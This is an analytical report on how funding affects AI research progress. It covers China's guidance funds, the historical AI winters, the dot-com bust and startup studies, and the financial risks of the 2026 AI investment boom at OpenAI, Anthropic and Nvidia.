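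The guidance funds also offer some evidence on whether money leads to progress. Government-backed firms increased the number of software products they made by around 500% by the end of 2023, a larger increase than at privately backed firms. But the privately backed firms had already produced three times as much software when they received their investment, and it is easier to grow quickly from a low base. Product counts also don't measure quality. Government and private funds both invested in 4,115 of the firms, and in about 71% of the cases that Beraja and colleagues could date, the government invested first. Private investors may have followed because officials had chosen well, or because official support makes a firm safer to invest in. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the innovation was worth the money.

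China's best models depend less on guidance funds than on the companies' own money. ByteDance, which developed the model in the Arena comparison, earns its money from TikTok and other apps. High-Flyer, a hedge fund, set up DeepSeek and paid for its early research. Neither company needed venture capital to build a competitive model. DeepSeek's large funding round in 2026 came more than a year after its success, so in that case outside money followed progress.

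The comparison with China therefore shows that a lab can approach the frontier without venture capital if it has another large source of money. It doesn't show that money is unimportant. A fair comparison would use labs' total research spending in each country, but those figures don't appear to exist.

### Learning from American models

Chinese labs can also build on American research without paying for it. They had the same access to Google's transformer paper as OpenAI did. They can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce those answers. American labs get ideas from Chinese ones too, since DeepSeek and other Chinese labs publish papers and release models that anyone can download.

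A rough estimate of how much this could matter assumes that the two countries shared no ideas, that research effort was proportional to the investment totals, and that each doubling of effort brought 1.07 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, as in Tadepalli's baseline. America's 5.7-fold lead in private investment would then make its models about 6.5 times as efficient, a lead of about two years if efficiency doubles every nine months. Including the guidance funds would reduce the lead to about one year.

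The actual lead is shorter than the calculated one. Both countries' labs have released stronger models since March 2026, and late in the year the best Chinese models with downloadable weights were some months behind the best American ones. The difference between the calculated and actual leads could be explained by ByteDance and other companies spending their own money, by shared ideas, or by money speeding up progress less than the calculation assumes. If shared ideas explain most of it, American venture capital has been speeding up progress in China as well, and its effect on both countries could be large even though the gap between them is small.

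## What happened to research when funding fell before?

AI research continued through every earlier fall in funding, though often on different topics and with different sponsors. The cuts of the 1970s hurt a few elite laboratories while the wider field kept growing. The slump that began in the late 1980s was more serious, and AI conferences took about 25 years to regain their earlier attendance. Later falls in venture capital hurt new startups much more than companies that had already raised money.

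### The cuts of the 1970s

Histories of AI usually describe two "AI winters", when funding and interest fell sharply. Douglas and Verstyuk date them to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, though many accounts end the second in 1993.

Early AI research was easy to cut because so few organisations paid for it. In the 1960s one US military body, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), reportedly provided more than half of the world's spending on AI (*There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Communications of the ACM). Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or any promise of specific results. The sums were small by today's standards. Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI (*Funding a Revolution*, National Research Council, 1999).

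In Britain, the cuts began with a dispute over Donald Michie's group in Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, for a report that would justify withdrawing the group's funding. Lighthill's 1973 report supported practical work on industrial automation and research on how the brain works, but opposed the more ambitious attempt to join the two in a science of machine intelligence.

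The American cuts had a different cause. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose, because many people during the Vietnam War thought the military had too much power over universities. The agency, now called DARPA, attached more conditions to its grants. It's unclear whether Lighthill's report had much influence outside Britain.

Losing a grant didn't necessarily end a research career. Peter Hart had worked on a robot at the Stanford Research Institute and moved to expert systems when ARPA's money for the robot ran out. Expert systems are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Hart later ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger and co-founded a startup, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

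Reliable totals for the cuts are hard to find, but one group's membership figures suggest the field as a whole didn't shrink. SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, so membership doubled about every 3.3 years during what should have been the worst of the AI winter. The ACM's total membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

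But joining a society costs much less than doing research, and many of the new members probably just wanted to read about AI. The laboratories that lost military money were also the leading ones. MIT, Stanford, the Stanford Research Institute and Carnegie Mellon still dominated the main international AI conference in 1977, which had nearly 1,000 registrants. Cuts at those four could have slowed the best research even while the number of people interested in AI almost tripled.

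### The bust of the late 1980s

Expert systems brought AI its first commercial boom. The best-known example, XCON, worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Startups sold tools for building similar systems. Two MIT spinoffs sold Lisp machines, which were expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI at the time.

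Governments joined in, partly out of fear of Japan, whose Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes.

In 1984 Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, described a worst case for the field at a conference. Autonomous vehicles would fail, Japan would give up on its Fifth Generation computing project, the startups would close, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund AI. Much of this happened within a few years.

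The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, according to *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article. General-purpose computers had overtaken them and cost far less. At the end of that year DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle, and in 1988 it stopped new spending on AI under the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's 2002 history of the programme, describes how DARPA's leaders turned instead to high-performance computing for numerical work, according to Communications of the ACM. The reasons included disappointing results and general budget cuts under President Reagan. The original goals of the Fifth Generation project quietly disappeared in the 1990s.

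Expert systems were also expensive to run. Customers had bought them to depend less on scarce experts, but then had to hire other specialists to look after them. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain the rules and software behind its systems. Few other companies could afford that, particularly since the boom had created a shortage of AI specialists and driven up their pay.

### How far spending and staff fell

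American spending on AI research was flat in the early 1990s. *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, a US Department of Commerce report with figures up to 1994, puts it at just above $200 million a year from 1990. The federal government paid about $150 million of this, including $125 million from the Defense Department. Businesses sponsored another 15–20%. Large companies also did research for their own use. The report has no measurements of this spending but estimates it at perhaps $50 million to $100 million.

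These figures start after the first cuts, so they can't show how far spending fell from its peak. A flat budget also shrank in real terms, because US consumer prices rose by about 11% between 1990 and 1993. The share of money going to applied work grew as the military asked for results, though basic research still made up about half of the total in 1993.

The Department of Commerce found that AI vendors' total revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, although dozens of firms entered and left the market. But four publicly traded vendors lost a combined $106 million over those six years, on revenue of $473 million. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* instead describes a slump in sales that put investors off AI startups. Both accounts could be right, because 1988 came just after the Lisp machine market collapsed, and growth looks larger when measured from a low starting point.

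The number of researchers is harder to trace, but combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Established professors don't seem to have left AI in large numbers, and universities kept teaching it. But grants became harder to get, so there were fewer places for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The slump therefore probably kept many people from starting careers in AI but drove out relatively few existing researchers.

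Funding didn't fall in every country. In South Korea, AI funding and the number of AI publications both rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### The research that survived

Some of the most important work of these years took place outside what people then called AI. IBM began researching speech recognition in the 1970s, hoping to create a new use for its mainframe computers. Its researchers trained statistical models on large amounts of text instead of writing grammar rules. By 1984 their system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. IBM applied the same methods to translation in the late 1980s, and by about 1992 they had become standard in language research.

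Companies supported neural networks too. From the mid-1980s, Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, trained them to read handwritten digits, using data from the US Postal Service. The technology went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of its creators, later led university groups in New York and Montreal, while AlexNet came from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto.

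The slump may even have helped these methods, because as researchers lost faith in expert systems, they became more open to statistics, robotics and neural networks. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares the 1980s with the present boom and notes that busts change research trends as well as commercial investment. If the Strategic Computing money had continued, much of it would probably have gone to more expert systems.

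The cuts may still have done harm. Neural networks remained a marginal topic until the 2010s, and with more grants their supporters might have made progress sooner. But limited computing power and data also held them back, and cuts to AI budgets didn't slow the improvement in chips.

Research was also much cheaper to keep going than it is today. A professor with a salary and a workstation could continue to study neural networks through a decade without large grants. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent as much on compute and infrastructure in a week as the United States spent on AI research in a year in the early 1990s, adjusted for inflation. Nobody could train a frontier model today on what was left after a severe cut.

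### Could the long series show a slowdown?

Douglas and Verstyuk observe that the two AI winters don't look like outliers in their long-run data on AI papers and patents. This is only weak evidence that funding cuts did little damage, because the series has just one observation per decade before 2000. The first winter began and ended between the observations for 1970 and 1980, so if researchers published less in 1975 but had caught up by 1980, the data would not show the slowdown.

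Even a long standstill might not stand out. Suppose that the number of papers stopped growing completely from 1974 to 1980. With a normal doubling time of ten years, the shortfall in 1980 would be

1 − 2^(−6/10) = 0.34

or 34%. The formula that Douglas and Verstyuk fit to the data accounts for 88% of the variation in papers, which implies that it typically misses by about 30% (assuming steady growth and observations from 1970 to 2022). A shortfall of 34% would therefore look much like an ordinary miss.

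The second winter is a better test because it lasted longer. If the number of papers published each year had stopped growing from 1987 to 2000, there would have been 59% fewer in 2000 than at the normal growth rate, which would be hard to overlook. If it had grown at half the normal rate, the shortfall would have been 36%, which could easily be missed. So the series is good evidence that the second winter didn't stop growth in publications, but it can't rule out a substantial slowdown in either winter.

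Researchers with smaller budgets can also keep publishing by choosing cheaper problems, so a steady number of papers could hide slower progress.

### The dot-com bust

The next big fall in funding affected technology companies in general. Investors had invested heavily in internet firms in the late 1990s. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the main index of the Nasdaq, the stock exchange where most of these firms traded, lost almost 80% of its value. American venture investment fell by roughly four fifths between 2000 and 2002.

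Total American R&D hardly fell by comparison. It declined in 2002 for the first time in almost 50 years, but only for one year, according to *Research and Development: Funds and Technology Linkages*, a chapter of the US National Science Foundation's science statistics. As a share of the economy, R&D fell from 2.7% to 2.6%. Most R&D took place in established companies, universities and government laboratories, which didn't depend on venture capital.

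Young companies fared much worse. In *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector*, Brown and Petersen (2007) studied six American industries, including computers, electronic components and drugs. They compared companies that had gone public since 1970 with older ones, and estimated how each company's R&D depended on its past R&D, its profits and the money it raised by selling shares, while allowing for changes in demand. Selling shares was the only source of finance that had a clear effect on R&D at the newer companies, and it had no clear effect at the older ones.

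R&D at the newer companies rose and fell with their share sales around 2000, while R&D at the older companies barely changed. This suggests that the supply of money mattered in its own right. If technology had simply become less promising in 2000, the older companies should have cut their research too. (The newer companies may have been working on riskier products, though, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

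The effect was large enough to matter for the whole economy, since by 2000 the newer companies in these six industries did about 24% of all R&D by American listed companies. *Financing innovation and growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) used similar models for high-tech firms and found that both profits and share sales affected R&D at young firms but not at mature ones. These effects were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s boom in American R&D.

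Stock markets supplied far more of this money than venture capitalists did. The leading newcomers in Brown and Petersen's study had each raised, on average, about $20 million in venture capital and more than $1 billion by selling shares to the public. A fall in share prices can therefore harm a growing company's research more than a fall in venture capital can.

The boom also left behind useful infrastructure. Telecommunications companies had borrowed heavily to lay much more optical fibre than internet traffic needed at the time. Several of them went bankrupt, including Global Crossing and WorldCom in 2002, but fibre lasts for decades, so the cables were still usable when demand caught up. Their new owners could sell capacity cheaply, which later helped online video and cloud computing to spread.

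Some of the companies also survived, though most internet companies were bad investments in 1999. The venture firm Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google early that year, near the height of the boom, and its stake was worth $4 billion by 2005. Google's profits later paid for the research that produced the transformer.

### Startups from hot and cold markets

Google was an unusual success, but there is wider evidence that booms produce both more failures and bigger successes. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American startups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004. They classed each of the 80 quarters as active or less active, based on how many new startups investors funded, and tracked what had become of each company by the end of 2010.

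| | Active quarters | Less active quarters |
|---|---|---|
| New startups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The last three rows cover only companies that went public. A company from an active quarter was more likely to fail, but if it succeeded, it was worth almost twice as much and its patents received more citations.

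The number of startups matters as much as their quality. In an average active quarter, about 21 of 213 startups (10%) later went public, compared with 12 of 95 (13%) in a less active quarter. About 68 startups from the active quarter failed, compared with 17 from the less active one. So when investors pull back, far fewer startups fail, but society also loses a few companies whose inventions would have been unusually valuable.

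Promising new fields attract investors and are also risky, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked for changes in venture funding that were unrelated to startups' prospects. Pension funds and university endowments often set one budget for private companies, covering both venture capital and buyout funds, which buy established businesses. When buyout funds raised a lot of money, venture capitalists usually had more to invest five to eight quarters later. The results were stronger when the analysis used only the changes in venture funding that buyout fundraising predicted.

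This is fairly good evidence that plentiful money makes investors more willing to experiment. The same investors, especially experienced ones, chose riskier startups when markets were active. But the link between active markets and failure is less than half as strong, though it doesn't disappear, without startups first funded in the dot-com years of 1998–2000. Buyout fundraising may also reflect general optimism about the economy, which could affect startups in other ways.

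### Venture-backed patents in recessions

A recession has the opposite effect on what investors choose. In *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) matched venture deals to 2.68 million patents that American firms obtained between 1976 and 2017, then compared the patents firms applied for during recessions with those they applied for in other months.

Investors made about 30% fewer early-stage deals during recessions, while the number of late-stage deals hardly changed. Venture-backed companies' share of all patents also fell by 5.6%, from about 3.6% to 3.4%, even after accounting for the lower amount of venture investment.

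The quality of the patents changed more than their number. Roughly 3% of early-stage startups' patents ranked among the most-cited 1% of patents from the same month in normal times, compared with about 2% in recessions. During recessions, their patents also relied less on academic research and drew on a narrower range of fields. Patents from late-stage companies showed no such decline.

Howell and colleagues found two signs that a shortage of money caused much of this. Startups that had raised funds in the six months before a recession kept producing highly cited patents, while other early-stage startups didn't. Individual companies' patents also didn't get worse when a recession began. Instead, investors started backing less inventive companies and saved more of their money for companies they already had stakes in.

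A loss in one industry can also hurt companies in another. Townsend, cited by Howell and colleagues, found that after the dot-com bust, venture firms with large holdings in information technology were more likely to stop funding their other companies, such as biotechnology startups. Some of these companies probably failed even though their own prospects were good.

The studies of young listed companies, hot markets and recessions all indicate that a fall in funding does the most damage to new companies with unusual ideas and no other income. The evidence is imperfect, though, because recessions and funding slumps don't always coincide, and much of what AI companies do is never patented.

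### The dip of 2022 and 2023

The most recent fall in funding had no visible effect on the most capable AI models. Private AI investment fell by 28% between 2021 and 2023, but in that period OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Anthropic, Google and Meta released competing models.

Much of the money for these models was already in place. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release, on computers that Microsoft had built for it after investing in the company in 2019. Other AI companies had raised large sums in the record year of 2021. They were in the same position as the startups in Howell and colleagues' study that had raised money just before a recession.

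Investors also put more money into generative AI companies, which mattered most for the frontier, in 2023 while they cut funding for other AI companies. In January 2023 Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts and, a few days later, a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Google and Meta were also cutting jobs, but they could pay for AI research from their advertising revenue.

So the leading labs never really experienced the slump. The episode shows that frontier research can continue while other AI companies lose funding, but it doesn't show that frontier research can continue without new money.

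A two-year dip is also too short to reveal much about the rest of the field. The number of newly funded AI companies fell by 15% in 2022 and was back above its 2021 level a year later. If a few startups that failed to get funding in 2022 would have found an important new method, the loss might not have shown for years, and nobody can observe it directly. Estimates of algorithmic progress are far too imprecise to detect a modest slowdown of a year or two.

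The recent dip came as interest rates rose in 2022 and investors withdrew from startups of every kind, whereas in the late 1980s customers and governments had lost faith in expert systems themselves. ChatGPT arrived in the middle of the recent dip and gave investors a new reason to fund AI just as they were cutting back elsewhere. The dip therefore offers almost no evidence about what would happen if investors became disappointed with AI itself.

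## Could the present investment boom reverse?

The boom could reverse. The frontier labs can't keep increasing the capital they raise at recent rates for more than a few years, because the sums would soon exceed investors' total wealth. Slower growth wouldn't necessarily end in a collapse, but the boom now depends on debt, on suppliers that invest in their own customers and on share prices based on expectations of very fast growth, so a modest disappointment could do a lot of damage. In early December 2026, OpenAI is struggling to complete a funding round, two weeks after Anthropic raised a record sum on the stock market.

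### Where the money comes from

Venture funds alone could not have paid for the boom, even in a record year. Before Anthropic went public, its backers included venture firms such as Sequoia and Lightspeed, as well as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia makes AI chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power, so some of the labs' largest investors are also their suppliers.

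The stock market has become another major source of funding. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November offering, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, raised in June. Together they raised $156 billion, not far below the $171 billion that startups worldwide raised from venture investors in the third quarter. SpaceX also builds rockets, so not all of its money is for AI. Even Google has announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

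Borrowing has grown almost as fast as venture funding. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, which is a doubling about every 15 months. These figures come from *美联储重磅报告* (Yicai, 2026), a summary of the November *Financial Stability Report* from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. This debt rose from less than 6% of the bonds issued by financially strong companies outside the finance industry in 2023 to about 31% in 2026.

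Seven companies have about $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that don't appear as debt on their balance sheets, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (2026). The debt that does appear there came to just over $800 billion in mid-2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). A company that agrees to rent a data centre for 15 years usually records no liability until the building is ready, although it can't easily get out of the agreement.

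### A circular deal in figures

In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to filling new data centres with millions of Nvidia chips. Nvidia planned to pay in stages, about $10 billion for each of the ten gigawatts of equipment OpenAI installed, and it may end up investing much less than the maximum. Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, notes that almost every warning of an AI bust mentions arrangements like this.

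Suppose that OpenAI needs $35 billion of Nvidia equipment for one gigawatt, and that Nvidia spends $10 billion making it. The deal then works like this:

1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion for new shares.
2. OpenAI finds another $25 billion from other investors, lenders or its own sales, and buys the equipment. (In practice a cloud company may buy it and rent it to OpenAI.)
3. Nvidia records $35 billion of sales and, after its production costs, a profit of $25 billion.
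4. Nvidia's cash rises by only $15 billion, because it gave the other $10 billion to OpenAI. In exchange it holds OpenAI shares worth $10 billion on paper.

The sale is real, since OpenAI gets working chips and most of the money comes from outside Nvidia. But $10 billion of Nvidia's reported profit now depends on OpenAI's value. Nvidia gains from both the chips and the shares if people pay OpenAI enough for its models, but otherwise it loses money on the shares just as OpenAI stops ordering chips.

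Anthropic has similar ties to Amazon and Google. PitchBook (2026) describes the two companies as Anthropic's largest shareholders and largest revenue counterparties, and warns that if either pulled back, it would hurt Anthropic's sales as well as its funding. Anthropic has in turn promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital.

Chip makers also support their customers with guarantees. When a small cloud company borrows money to buy chips and offers them as security, the manufacturer may promise the lender that the chips will keep a minimum value. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees that $10 billion worth of chips will still sell for $4 billion after three years. If demand for AI falls and they sell for only $1.5 billion, the manufacturer owes $2.5 billion at a time when it is also selling fewer new chips. The Federal Reserve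 concludes that companies in such arrangements may be far more exposed to a downturn than their balance-sheet liabilities suggest.

### How a fall would spread

If OpenAI's sales stayed flat and it raised less money than planned, it would have to buy less compute, perhaps by renegotiating contracts such as its $300 billion agreement with Oracle. Companies that had borrowed to build data centres for OpenAI would then have less income to repay their loans. Lenders would become more cautious, developers would postpone new data centres, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips and have less profit to invest in AI companies. Even a lab with growing sales might then find it harder to raise money.

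Banks could spread the losses further. EconoTimes reports that the largest American banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, private lenders and electricity companies involved in the build-out. This is the amount at stake, not a forecast of losses, and very profitable companies probably owe much of it.

A small example of this came on 4 December 2026, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, were down 12% that day and Nvidia's were down 8%. A Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive the day before probably explains some of Nvidia's fall. Anthropic's shares hardly moved, so investors seem to have seen the news more as a problem for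 OpenAI and its suppliers than for AI as a whole. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a similar drop in October.

How far a fall spreads also depends on how easily the labs can leave their contracts. InterCapital lists three large compute agreements that Anthropic has signed. One, worth up to $45 billion, allows either side to withdraw with 90 days' notice. A clause like this would help a lab survive a slump but leave its supplier with the data centre and the debt.

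### Revenue against spending

OpenAI and Anthropic both increased their revenue by almost half between the second and third quarters of 2026, but OpenAI lost far more money.

| Billions of dollars | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| Revenue, third quarter | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | −10.9 | about +2.5 |
| Operating result, third quarter | −13.5 | −0.6 |
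| Available money | 130 | 146.6 |

The adjusted figures leave out some real costs. For OpenAI, they exclude $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding this to the adjusted loss of $10.9 billion gives the $13.5 billion loss reported in Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The revenue figures aren't fully comparable either. According to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

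OpenAI's finances were improving until September. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $1.50 in the second. But its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. Forlini attributes this partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2 at a time when Google and Amazon were releasing popular new models. OpenAI says it is still growing rapidly and that its annualised revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter.

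OpenAI has about $130 billion, enough for almost three years at the $45 billion it expects to use in 2026. If its yearly cash use doubled each year, the money would last until early 2028. But it is having trouble raising more. In November it was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Forlini reports that OpenAI has since lowered both the valuation and the amount, and still can't easily fill a $20 billion round.

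Anthropic loses little money now but has committed to spending a great deal later. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts these commitments at $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

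Whether Anthropic can afford this depends almost entirely on its growth. Over ten years, the $895.4 billion would average about $90 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter pace ($68 billion a year). Compute and infrastructure took up about 59% of revenue in that quarter. To keep to that share, Anthropic would need revenue of about $152 billion a year, 2.2 times the current pace. It would reach that level in about six months if sales kept growing by 47% a quarter, or in a little over two years if they grew by 10% a quarter.

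Chip sales are much larger than the labs' revenue. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres accounted for about 93% of its sales, or $108 billion, four times the combined third-quarter revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. This doesn't prove that companies are buying too many chips, because chips last for several years and many do other work, such as choosing advertisements. But the labs' customers don't yet spend nearly enough to pay for the build-out, so the rest of the money has to come from the cloud companies' other businesses, investors and lenders.

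### The limit on available capital

By September 2025 OpenAI had raised about $62 billion since its founding, Anthropic about $30 billion and xAI about $22 billion. Those totals had been growing 2.2-fold, 3.5-fold and 3.3-fold a year. Extending the trends gives impossible sums within a few years:

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | $280 billion | $270 billion | $230 billion | All US venture capital under management: $1.2 trillion |
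| July 2030 | $3 trillion | $12 trillion | $8 trillion | All sovereign wealth funds: $14.3 trillion. US bond market: $58.2 trillion |
| July 2033 | $34 trillion | $520 trillion | $310 trillion | All the world's wealth: about $500 trillion |

Anthropic has so far stayed ahead of its trend. It had raised $141 billion by the time it published its prospectus, and its stock-market offering brought the total to about $222 billion, almost twice what the trend implies for November 2026.

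The number of years until a total K, growing by a factor g each year, reaches a limit W is

t = ln(W / K) / ln g

For Anthropic, with K at $222 billion, g at 3.5 and W at $500 trillion, t is 6.2 years. This result depends far more on the growth rate than on the exact limit. If the world were twice as rich, Anthropic would reach the limit less than seven months later. If its total doubled only every two years, it would take 22 years to reach $500 trillion.

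In practice the limit is much closer, because most of the world's wealth consists of homes, businesses and other things that their owners can't or won't exchange for shares in an AI company. To stay on a 3.5-fold trend for one more year, Anthropic would have to raise another $555 billion, more than all American startups raised in the record first nine months of 2026. So the labs' fundraising will almost certainly slow within a year or two.

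A slowdown of this kind is very different from a collapse. If Anthropic raised a steady $150 billion a year, the total it has raised would grow by 68% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third, even though the yearly amount stayed the same. A profitable lab could also raise less because it needed less outside money. In 2025, OpenAI projected that its spending on research compute would grow by less each year towards 2030.

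Share prices are more sensitive to growth. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 4 December they were 45% above the offer price, which valued the company at about $2.2 trillion, or 32 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

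A rough calculation shows how much growth that price assumes. Suppose investors want a return of 12% a year and expect the company to be worth six times its revenue in five years' time, when it is more mature. Revenue then has to grow by a factor of

(32 / 6) × 1.12^5 ≈ 9.4

or 57% a year, to about $640 billion. If it grew by 30% a year instead, it would still almost quadruple, but the shares would be worth only about 40% of their price today. The result depends on the assumed multiple of six, which is a guess. Still, investors could lose more than half their money on a company whose sales were growing very well.

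### The case that this is a bubble

Smith, an economist, argued in October 2025 that America's future could depend on whether AI "slightly disappoints". The calculation above gives one reason why a slight disappointment might be enough. Rana Foroohar, a *Financial Times* columnist, worries about Nvidia's lending to and investment in its customers, which she compares to a Jenga tower in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (2026).

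Central banks have given similar warnings. The Bank of England said in October 2025 that the shares of AI-focused companies looked expensive and that the risk of a sharp fall had grown. In its November 2026 report, the Federal Reserve attributed high share prices partly to enthusiasm for AI, and found that investors were accepting unusually little extra return for holding shares instead of safe government bonds. It also judged that investment in data centres could soon grow faster than telecommunications investment did in the 1990s, before the dot-com bust.

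Financial firms are worried too. The Federal Reserve asks market contacts which shocks could most harm the American financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. 赵 (2026) reports in *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* that 87% named AI in the latest survey, up from 50% in May. These percentages are less precise than they look, since only 20 people answered the spring survey, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*. The respondents also had several different dangers in mind, including cyberattacks that use AI.

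Debt makes the warnings more serious than they were a year ago. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said the AI boom could end in a bust like the dot-com one. But he thought a bust was less likely to damage the wider financial system, because companies had not relied on debt to pay for the boom. Companies took on $680 billion of new debt in ten months of 2026, so this reassurance is now weaker.

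### The case that it isn't

Many dot-com companies had hardly any customers, whereas the leading AI companies have sales few firms have ever matched. Anthropic's revenue rose about 12-fold in a year. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, made this comparison in October 2025, saying that the companies behind the AI boom actually had earnings. American companies' expected profits have also risen faster than their share prices over the past year, so their shares have become slightly cheaper relative to expected profits.

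The largest buyers of chips can also pay for many of them from their own profits. The Federal Reserve notes that strong cash flow has reduced the big cloud companies' need to borrow, at least until this year. A company that borrowed most of the cost of its data centres might go bankrupt in a downturn, but Google or Microsoft could write off a bad investment and carry on.

There is little sign yet of the kind of unused capacity that telecommunications companies had after the dot-com boom. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on short-term compute, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts. Anthropic would have no reason to pay this premium unless it needed more compute than it already had.

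Those who expect further growth can point to how little the labs earn per user. One OpenAI investor calculated in 2025 that two billion ChatGPT users would bring in $120 billion a year if each generated $5 a month from subscriptions or advertisements. That is 2.4 times OpenAI's current annualised revenue, and it excludes revenue from businesses.

These arguments are strong evidence that AI is a real business, but weaker evidence that the present level of investment will last. Railways and the internet were real businesses too, and many of their early investors still lost their money. Cash-rich companies are unlikely to go bankrupt, but nothing forces them to keep buying chips, and they could cut their orders within a few quarters if the returns disappointed them. Some of the labs' revenue also comes from startups that pay for models with venture capital, so a fall in funding would reduce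 sales as well. (The labs don't publish how much.)

The disagreement is mostly about how much more work AI will be able to do. If five million programmers each paid $20,000 a year for AI tools, the market would be worth $100 billion a year, which is less than the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. To earn enough revenue to justify Anthropic's share price, the labs need to sell AI that does a large part of the work in many other professions. AI is improving quickly enough to make this possible, but customers may adopt it more slowly than investors expect, and competition could push down prices. A sharp fall in AI share prices within the next few years therefore seems quite likely, but a lasting fall in demand for AI seems much less likely.

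### What happened to Character.AI

Investors once valued Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, at more than $1 billion. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Futurism, 2026) reported that the company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of that valuation, according to the company's announcement. A court still has to approve the sale.

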